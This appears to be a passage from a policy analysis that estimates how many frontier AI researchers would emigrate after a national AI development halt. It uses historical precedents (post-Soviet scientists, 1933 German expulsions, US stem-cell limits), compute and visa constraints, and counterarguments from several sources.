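Western governments feared that poverty would drive weapons scientists to sell their skills, so they paid them to do civilian research. The largest effort was the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, the precedent that MIRI's drafters cite. Russia, the United States and other governments founded it in 1992 to fund scientists' work at their own institutes. The Scientist's *From Russia, with Labs* describes a staff of about 170 in touch with thousands of scientists at more than 700 institutes. This contact also let foreign governments see who was still working where. The center depended on Russia's consent, and Russia withdrew in 2015.

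Nobody has measured how many departures the centre prevented. The best evidence is again Ball and Gerber's survey, half of whose respondents had received a Western grant of some kind. Among those recipients, 12% would consider working in one of the four countries, compared with 25% of everyone else. (Weighting the two groups equally gives 18.5%, a little below the 21% that Ball reported for the whole sample, so one of the figures probably has a different base.)

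The gap could exaggerate the effect of the grants. A scientist who wins a Western grant probably has better English, publications and contacts, and so has more attractive options than North Korea. Scientists who applied and were turned down would make a fairer comparison, but Ball's lecture grouped them with people who never applied. The American programme that supported the Moscow centre also funded the survey, so the sponsor had an interest in the result.

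Russian grants did not reduce scientists' willingness to go, according to an earlier conference version of *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. This difference from Western grants matters for AI because a government that halted development would be paying its own researchers, as Russia did. Russian grants may have been too small to have an effect. But if Western grants worked by keeping scientists in contact with colleagues abroad, domestic funding for safer research might persuade fewer researchers to stay than the Soviet precedent suggests.

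Ina Ganguli's study of a different programme has a much stronger design. In 1993 the financier George Soros paid $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 Soviet scientists who had published at least three papers since 1988. The scientists did basic research, mostly unrelated to weapons. Because the publication rule was fixed, Ganguli could compare scientists who barely qualified with those who barely missed. An applicant with two recent papers and a third from 1988 got the money, but usually not if the third was from 1987.

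For scientists near the cutoff, the grant raised the share still publishing five to nine years later by 40 percentage points, from about 50%. Most of that effect was among scientists outside Moscow, where other jobs and grants were scarce. The estimate is imprecise because meeting the cutoff raised the chance of receiving a grant by only 15 percentage points. Ganguli (2017), the published version, still finds that the grants kept many people in science.

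The effect on emigration was less consistent. The $500 grants made no clear difference overall, but in Moscow they cut the rate of emigration among scientists who kept publishing by 32 percentage points. That estimate comes from one subgroup and may be too high. A second grant, $1,000 for the research teams of about 2,000 leading scientists, seems to have made it easier for the team leaders to leave. Ganguli suggests that the money kept them productive and therefore attractive to foreign employers.

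A government that funded former frontier researchers to do safety work would face the same problem. Researchers would be more willing to take jobs closer to their old work, but those jobs would also keep them more employable abroad.

### Expulsion from Germany, and what receiving countries gained

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, including the universities. Between 13% and 18% of university physicists, chemists and mathematicians lost their posts, most of them within two years, and the majority emigrated. Research in these fields continued, and most scientists who kept their posts stayed in Germany. Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2024) found in *Persecution and Escape* that dismissed academics were more likely to emigrate if they knew colleagues who had left early, and that they tended to move to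 the same places.

The chemists among them increased American invention in their fields. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, compared American patents in the émigrés' research fields with American patents in the fields of other German chemists. American inventors patented 31% more in the émigrés' fields after 1933. The increase came from inventors new to those fields, and established inventors did not become more productive.

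Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of Soviet émigrés became less productive. They were also more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing. The total output of the existing American mathematicians fell, and the émigrés' output made up the difference.

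Mathematics departments had a fairly fixed number of posts, so each arrival competed with somebody already there, whereas the chemical industry could expand to use new ideas. Frontier AI could resemble either. If a country's laboratories already use all their chips, a newcomer's experiments displace a local researcher's, and the country gains only the difference in quality between the two. A country that is buying chips quickly can run both researchers' experiments.

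A separate paper by Ganguli supports the view that people carry tacit knowledge with them when they migrate. It found that after a Russian scientist moved to the United States, Americans cited that scientist's Soviet-era articles more often than similar articles by scientists who had stayed behind. The articles had been in print for years, but now someone was on hand to explain or promote them. The increase was greater in chemistry and the life sciences than in physics and mathematics. Chemistry and biology involve more laboratory technique, and in that respect training a large model is probably closer to them than to mathematics.

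### How an AI halt would differ

| | US stem cells, 2001 | Soviet science, 1991 | German universities, 1933 | A US halt on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What closed | Federal money for new embryonic lines | Most state funding for science | Posts for Jews and political opponents | All training above a limit |
| Other work at home | State-funded and adult-cell research | Trade and manual work | Very little for those dismissed | Well-paid software and AI work |
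| Equipment needed | An ordinary biology laboratory | Almost none for mathematics | Varied by field | Thousands of chips |
| Places to go | Other US states, Britain, Singapore | Much of the West | Countries willing to admit refugees | Countries that had not halted |
| Who left the country | No lasting rise | Nearly a tenth of mathematicians | Most of those dismissed | Unknown |

A halt to frontier AI development would leave researchers fewer options at home than the stem-cell policy did. The scientists Levine studied could apply for private or state money, and those who disliked their own state's rules could move to California. No American state could exempt researchers from a federal ban on training, so the stem-cell figures probably underestimate how many AI researchers would move abroad. AI researchers whose work stayed legal would be in much the same position as the stem-cell scientists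 who switched to adult cells.

Pay would give researchers from a halted laboratory less reason to emigrate than it gave Soviet physicists, most of whom stayed even though they could multiply their income many times over by leaving. An engineer from a halted laboratory could earn a high salary at an American bank or software company without moving house, and some already have enough money to stop working. Foreign laboratories can raise their offers, as Chinese companies have done, but they can't match the increase in pay that came with moving from Moscow to New Jersey in 1993.

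The need for costly equipment would also hold people back, mainly by limiting where they could go. A specialist in large training runs needs an employer with enough chips, so after an American halt most of those who wanted to continue would have to choose among a handful of companies, many of them Chinese. The history of stem-cell funding suggests that a government elsewhere could quickly widen their options with a credible promise of funding. In a survey by Levine, scientists outside New Jersey rated their interest in working there at 3.0 out of ten on average, and at 6.9 if the state were to spend $380 million on stem-cell research. The state legislature didn't approve the full plan, so nobody knows how many would have come.

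AI researchers probably differ most from the scientists in these earlier cases in where they come from, which suggests that more of them would leave. About a third of the laboratory heads in Levine's stem-cell survey were born abroad, whereas two thirds of leading US-based AI researchers took their first degree abroad. Many of those AI researchers could go home, an option that Soviet scientists who wanted to leave did not have.

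Whether researchers agree with a halt would also affect how many leave, and the earlier cases are a poor guide to this. Stem-cell scientists mostly thought the limits were a mistake, and they could reasonably hope that a new president would remove them. Some AI researchers would agree with a halt, and more than a thousand have already asked for the means to slow down. Ball found similar support in Russia, where most respondents favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Such support should lower the leaving rate, but it would do little to stop researchers who think the halt is wrong, whom foreign laboratories would approach first.

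Interest in the work itself can also make people leave. CISRus' *Russian Scientists in the USA* (2025) draws on interviews with scientists who left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. All of them, from mathematicians to sociologists, said they left mainly because they feared that Russian science would be cut off from the rest of the world and that they could no longer do "real science". Many emigrants of the 1990s had been willing to take any job, but the interviewees could not imagine working outside their fields. The study covers only people who left, so it can't show how common these feelings were among Russian scientists. Researchers who have spent their careers at the frontier of AI may well share them.

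The 2025 cuts to American research funding could eventually provide a closer comparison, because they affect a country with a large immigrant scientific workforce. Ganguli said at a November 2025 briefing that many supporters of science feared a mass exodus of both immigrant and American-born scientists, according to *Will cuts in science funding and immigration crackdowns spur a U.S. brain drain?* (2025), from the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing. Reliable counts of how many scientists have left will take years to appear.

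All of these cases differ from AI in who employs the scientists. Stem-cell researchers, Soviet mathematicians and German chemists mostly worked for universities or the state, and each had to find a new post abroad alone or through friends. American AI laboratories are companies with offices in London, Zurich and other cities. If a halt did not cover those offices, a company could move whole teams there, with salaries and visas arranged in advance. Levine's laboratory heads cared most about their collaborators when they considered moving, and such a transfer would let researchers keep theirs.

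## A worked estimate for a halt in one country or several

If the United States alone halted frontier AI development, about 66% of the world's leading researchers would work outside its reach, based on authors at NeurIPS 2025. If researchers kept leaving at the recent rate, emigration would add about 2 percentage points over three years. Counting the staff of frontier laboratories instead could lower the 66% to 25%, so an analyst has to decide whom to count before estimating how many might leave.

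### The calculation with conference authors

The share of the world's researchers who would leave a halting country and continue frontier work elsewhere is

*M* = *H* × [1 − (1 − *r*)³] × *a* × *f* × *c*

*H* is the share of researchers who work in the halting country, and *r* is the yearly leaving rate, so the term in square brackets is the fraction of them who leave within three years. The last three terms reduce the estimate to leavers whom another country admits (*a*), who stay in frontier work (*f*), and who join a team with enough chips for their work (*c*).

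For an American halt, the Carnegie Endowment's count of NeurIPS authors gives *H* = 34.2%, and the follow-up of Chinese-origin researchers gives *r* = 2.3%.

1. Over three years, 1 − 0.977³ = 6.7% of the researchers leave.
2. That is 34.2 × 0.067 = 2.3 points of the world total.
3. If nine in ten leavers get in, eight in ten of those stay in frontier work and half of those find a team with enough chips, the discounts multiply to 0.36, and 0.8 points remain.

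Nobody has measured the three discounts for a halt, so those values are placeholders. The follow-up gives a rough check on them. Of the ten people whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced to China, only four founded start-ups or took leading roles at technology companies. If the other six could not do frontier work, the combined discount would be 0.4. The follow-up also counted only people who already had posts abroad, so *a* should be close to 1 at today's leaving rate. The value of *a* matters more if a halt leads many people to leave before they have arranged a job or a visa.

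If the leaving rate were ten times as high, at 23% a year, 54% of the researchers would leave within three years. That would add 18.6 points before the discounts and 6.7 after them. Among the earlier cases, only the expulsions from German universities approached such a rate, while the American limits on stem-cell funding produced no lasting rise in emigration. The tenfold rate is therefore better used as a stress test than as a forecast.

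The 2.3% annual rate describes researchers of Chinese origin, who make up only about a third of US-based authors. If Chinese-origin authors leave at that rate, Americans at 0.5% a year and everyone else at 5%, a little below the rate for European AI graduates, then about 84 of the 1,250 Chinese-origin authors, 18 of the 1,214 American-origin authors and 150 of the 1,050 others would leave within three years. That is 7.2% overall, compared with 6.7% if everyone leaves at 2.3% a year. The single rate is good enough for estimating the total, but not for estimating where people would go, since the largest group of leavers would probably not be Chinese.

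### Halts in China, or in both countries

A halt in China would not cover the 59% of conference authors who work elsewhere. Any estimate of how many AI researchers would leave China after a halt is a guess, because no study has measured how often they leave now and the country's exit rules could lower the rate.

A joint halt would cover 75% of authors and leave 25% outside. Applying the 2.3% rate to everyone covered would add 5 points to the share outside, but that is too high because ten of the thirteen people who left in the follow-up went to China. If Chinese laboratories were also closed, only the three who went to other countries would count, which is about 0.5% a year. Using that rate for Chinese-origin researchers in both countries, and the earlier assumed rates for everyone else, lowers the addition to about 2.4 points. The true figure probably lies between the two, because some people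 who would have gone to China might choose Canada or Britain instead.

### The same calculation with laboratory staff

A count of laboratory staff by country would be more useful for estimating the effects of a halt than a count of conference authors, but nobody publishes one, and company headcounts are a poor substitute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power, money and staff behind AI, warns that its staff figures are not directly comparable across companies, because many OpenAI employees do support work that other parts of Google do for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI also found that sales and customer jobs rose from 17% to 31% of job openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

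Headcounts go out of date quickly too. Business Report's *How the AI arms race has become a war for talent* reports that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. At that pace, a two-year-old figure for Anthropic would be too low by a factor of six.

The location of AI chips offers a rough stand-in. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (the combined speed of linked AI chips) and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. Large training runs are at least as concentrated. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* attributes nearly all of the estimated computation behind frontier models to the United States and China.

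A country's share of chips can differ from its share of researchers, though. Google DeepMind's researchers in London can train models on chips in America, and Chinese laboratories probably have fewer chips per researcher. Both suggest that the American share of staff is below 75%. The table therefore also uses 50%, which seems low for the home of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and much of Google's AI work.

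| Who is counted, and who halts | Share in halting countries | Share outside at the start | Added in three years at 2.3% a year | Added at 23% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors, US halt | 34% | 66% | 2.3 points | 18.6 points |
| Conference authors, US and Chinese halt | 75% | 25% | 5.0 points | 40.7 points |
| Laboratory staff, US halt, high American share | 75% | 25% | 5.1 points | 40.8 points |
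| Laboratory staff, US halt, low American share | 50% | 50% | 3.4 points | 27.2 points |
| Laboratory staff, US and Chinese halt | 90% | 10% | 6.1 points | 48.9 points |

All the added points are calculated before the discounts. For an American halt, counting laboratory staff instead of conference authors lowers the share outside the United States by 16 to 41 points, while emigration at today's rate raises it by only 2 to 5. The leaving rate would have to rise several times over to matter as much as the choice of whom to count. The best way to improve the estimate in a week would be to find out which offices the laboratories' staff work in.

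A halt looks more effective by the laboratory count, but emigration also matters more to the countries that receive the researchers. By the conference count, emigration would add 2.3 points to 66, enlarging the outside workforce by 3.5%. By the laboratory count with the high American share, it would add 5.1 points to 25, an increase of 20%. At ten times that emigration rate, the outside workforce would more than double.

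A narrower count includes only the people critical to frontier development, and Scher and colleagues put their number in the hundreds. If there are 500, and 375 of them work in the United States, about 25 would leave within three years at today's rate and about 200 at ten times that rate. Suppose each of the 25 knows 5% of a laboratory's private methods, independently of the others. If they all joined one employer, it would gain about 72% of those methods. If they spread evenly over five employers, each would gain about 23%. An estimate for this group should therefore include where the leavers go as well as how many leave.

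### Teams and money for the movers

Researchers could move most easily to offices that already exist. According to Business Report, 25% of the researchers who left Google DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. All three are American companies with offices in London, so some of these people may have changed employer without changing city. Constantin (2026) writes in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* that Anthropic and OpenAI are taking record amounts of office space there, and that the boom is squeezing local start-ups.

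If an American halt also covered companies' foreign offices, those in London, including Google DeepMind's, would have to stop frontier development too, and researchers who left the United States would need laboratories independent of those companies.

Departing researchers recently founded two large AI companies in Europe. David Silver left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence in London, which aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026). Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (2026) reports that by September six more people had the title of cofounder, four of them Silver's former colleagues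 at Google DeepMind.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, raised $1.03 billion for his Paris startup, Advanced Machine Intelligence, before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The company is working on systems that can navigate the physical world, so it may not suit someone whose skill is training large language models. Mistral would suit them better. Five of the 14 researchers who wrote Meta's first LLaMA paper eventually founded or joined Mistral, and only three were still at Meta by May 2025, according to the Korean newspaper 세계일보.

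Investors have been willing to fund new AI laboratories before they have a product to sell. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories that raised $23 billion in two years, though fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Several of the best-known ones are American. *Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean Quits After 27 Years* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Dean left Google in August 2026 and founded Discovery Loop with backing from Google's parent company, Alphabet. A halt would close this option at home, so some people who now leave a large laboratory for a nearby start-up would have to choose between giving up frontier work and emigrating.

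Much of the funding for European AI companies is American as well. Two American venture capital firms, Sequoia and Lightspeed, led Ineffable's funding round, and Google Cloud supplies its computing power. Segye Ilbo reports that 73% of the lead investors in large late-stage investments in European AI companies were American. A US government that wanted to make its halt effective could therefore try to cut off European laboratories' funds and chips, which would hurt them more than losing a few recruits.

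### Chips, power and visas by destination

Some places that attract researchers lack room for large clusters. The power figures below come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which assumes companies will complete most of their announced projects. For comparison, the data centres OpenAI used at the end of 2025 drew 1.9 gigawatts (GW) in total.

| Destination | Computing power | Way in for a foreign researcher |
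|---|---|---|
| China | About 15% of world cluster performance in May 2025 | Citizens need no visa; a new visa for young scientists needs no employer |
| United Kingdom | More than 0.5 GW at its largest sites by 2031 | Global Talent visa, up to five years, no job offer needed |
| France | Gigawatt-scale projects by 2031 | Talent permit, up to four years |
| Gulf states | 5 GW announced in the United Arab Emirates, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia | Ten-year residence for scientists in the Emirates |
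| Singapore | Little spare land or power; the government rations new data centres | Five-year pass for very high earners and leading scientists |
| Canada | 3.6 GW announced at two sites | Work permits for H-1B holders in 2023; applicants filled 10,000 places within two days |

The Canadian offer shows how quickly people in the United States apply when another country makes it easier to move there. But applying takes little effort, and the permit did not oblige anyone to move.

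The Gulf has electricity and money but few frontier researchers. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment ranked the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive countries for data centres, and found that how quickly a site can start running matters most. It estimated that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Speed would matter even more after a halt, because researchers without chips get out of practice.

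Interface ranks Singapore first in the world for AI professionals per person, at 6.9 for every 1,000 inhabitants, but the country has little room for the computing clusters they would need.

Most of the computing power Europe plans to add has not been built. Mistral plans to reach up to 1 GW by 2030, about half of what OpenAI had in 2025. The European Union is taking bids for up to seven large AI computing sites, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion of private money. It will not choose the builders until early 2027. France issued 15.9% fewer visas to salaried workers in 2025, according to provisional figures that Interface cites.

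Many researchers who did not go home would probably look to Britain first. Aiken and colleagues asked graduates of American AI doctoral programmes where else they had considered studying. Excluding home countries, Britain was the most common answer, and 8% to 11% named each of Canada, Germany and Switzerland. Everyone who had considered China was born there. Britain has the research teams and visas that movers would need, so their main difficulty there would be getting enough chips.

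### Why chips limit how many people can move

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American-owned developers used at the end of 2025, in H100 chip equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The total is 6.1 million, though some of the individual figures could be off by a third or more. OpenAI split its chips roughly evenly between research and serving customers. If the others did the same, and the top companies had 5,000 technical staff between them, there were about 600 H100 equivalents per person for research.

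A new laboratory can't offer that to many people. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on rented computing power in 2025. OpenAI's fleet averaged about 1.07 million H100s over the year, so a year's rent was about $15,000 each. Rental prices have since risen by about 30%. At current prices, Ineffable's entire $1.1 billion would rent about 56,000 H100s for a year, enough for about 90 people at the American standard, with nothing left for salaries. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, more than twice what the 29 new laboratories have raised altogether.

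The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how many researchers could continue frontier work by moving to countries other than China. The world had computing power equal to 17.1 million H100s, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If 10% of that is outside the United States and China, and its owners gave a generous quarter of it to newly arrived frontier researchers, those researchers would have about 430,000 H100s, enough to support about 700 people.

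| | Leaving rate of 2.3% a year | Leaving rate of 23% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff in the United States | 3,750 | 3,750 |
| Leave within three years | 250 | 2,040 |
| Gain entry and stay in frontier work | 180 | 1,470 |
| Find enough chips outside China | 180 | 700 |
| Share of the world's laboratory staff | 3.6% | 14% |

In this version, a tenfold rise in the leaving rate moves only four times as many people into frontier work, so the value of *c* should fall as more people leave. The placeholder of one half is about right for a mass departure but too low at today's rate. Some of those who don't find frontier work elsewhere could go to China, but its laboratories already have staff for the chips they own, so a newcomer would partly displace someone else.

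This ceiling could rise, however. Factories would still be producing chips, and if American laboratories stopped buying them for training, foreign laboratories could get more of them at lower prices, unless Washington blocked the exports. The American frontier would also have stopped advancing, which would make it easier for researchers who moved to catch up. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a laboratory could match the last American model after two years with a ninth of the chips. Breaking the limit in a halt takes far less computation than competing at the frontier. Ineffable's hypothetical 56,000 chips would pass MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about five hours.

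### The case that a halt hands researchers to rivals

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, makes the fullest version of this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She thinks governments are very unlikely to agree on a global pause, because each would gain so much by staying out. She expects a pause in some Western countries to cause a brain drain to laboratories elsewhere, led by the people least concerned about safety, who could work remotely without emigrating. She also expects governments that had not paused to invest heavily to overtake those that had. Belrose opposes a global pause too, because she fears that enforcing one would lead to tyranny, so evidence that few people emigrate would not by itself change her mind.

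Others worry more about losing the lead in AI than about losing researchers. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that advocates of a unilateral halt overlook how it might erode the advantages that democracies hold over China. American laboratories and policymakers share this fear, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even ControlAI, which wants to prohibit superintelligence, concedes in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that American companies could respond to a ban on data centres by building in the United Arab Emirates or China. It concludes that governments should prohibit superintelligence itself instead.

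These arguments combine the loss of work that stops with the loss of work that moves abroad, which the estimate counts separately. An American halt would give up most of the lead by stopping American work, whether or not anyone emigrated. Three quarters of the world's laboratory staff are in the United States, so at today's leaving rate a halt would idle about 71 percent of the world total and move fewer than 4 percent abroad. The objection that the lead would pass to China therefore barely depends on emigration, while the objection that the work would continue elsewhere at nearly full speed requires a much higher leaving rate and enough chips for those who leave.

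The most detailed reply comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Its *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that a president would not need Congress to stop a company from relocating. Export rules cover the chips, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A frontier company would need to move millions of chips, while smugglers often move a few thousand at a time. Individuals could still leave with their own money, but Redwood thinks what they remember is probably not enough to compete with American companies.

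That last claim is the weakest part of the reply, because a halt would stop the American competitors. Mistral's founders rebuilt their training software in three months, and Yao Shunyu rebuilt Tencent's training framework soon after he arrived. Redwood Research makes a stronger point about chips and money, which Mistral and Tencent both had.

The follow-up found that most people stay, which supporters of a halt can also cite. But an average is weak evidence about the few people who matter most, and one of those who left founded Moonshot AI. Mistral's first model had only 18 authors, fewer than the 25 critical people who would leave at today's rate. With enough chips, a few dozen people can probably build a good model within a year or two. They probably can't keep up with a laboratory of thousands that is still running, so they would matter most if every large laboratory had stopped.

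A halt would also change how much researchers want to move, and it could push them either way. Those whose work became illegal would have a new reason to leave, and some would have only 60 days on their visas to decide. Others would welcome the halt. According to Axios, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called for coordination to slow the race. He would probably not be among the first to take a job in Abu Dhabi, though a halt in one country is not the coordination he asked for.

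Belrose's point about who leaves holds even if few people do. If 30% of laboratory staff worry a great deal about safety and leave at 1% a year, while the rest leave at 5%, the worried group would make up only 8% of the leavers. The laboratories that hired the leavers would be less cautious than the ones that closed.

### Checks that would show the estimate to be wrong

An analyst can run the first two of these checks before any halt. The others need a halt to have begun.

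- **Staff by office.** Laboratories know where their technical staff work, and a government could ask them. An American share outside the range of 50% to 75% would make the laboratory rows in the first table wrong from the start.
- **The ordinary leaving rate.** If a new follow-up of US-based researchers found 5% leaving in a year, every figure for emigration at today's rate would roughly double.
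- **Departures from a named list.** OpenAI credited 483 people on GPT-5. At 2.3% a year, about six of them would move abroad in the first six months of a halt, and at 23% about 59. A dozen or more would be hard to explain as chance at the lower rate.
- **Where the leavers gather.** If half of them join the same one or two employers, the know-how that arrives will exceed what their number suggests.
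- **The price of renting chips abroad.** A fall after the halt would mean that foreign laboratories have room for more people than the ceiling of 700 allows. A rise would mean that movers are competing for the same machines.
- **Hiring without moving.** The estimate treats everyone who stays as idle. Foreign laboratories that employ people remotely in the halting country would make it too low, and migration data would never show it.
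- **The models themselves.** Scher and colleagues expected the nearest Chinese company to catch up with a paused United States in about six months. If one did so in three although hardly anyone had moved, a headcount would be the wrong measure, and published methods or stolen files would be likelier explanations.
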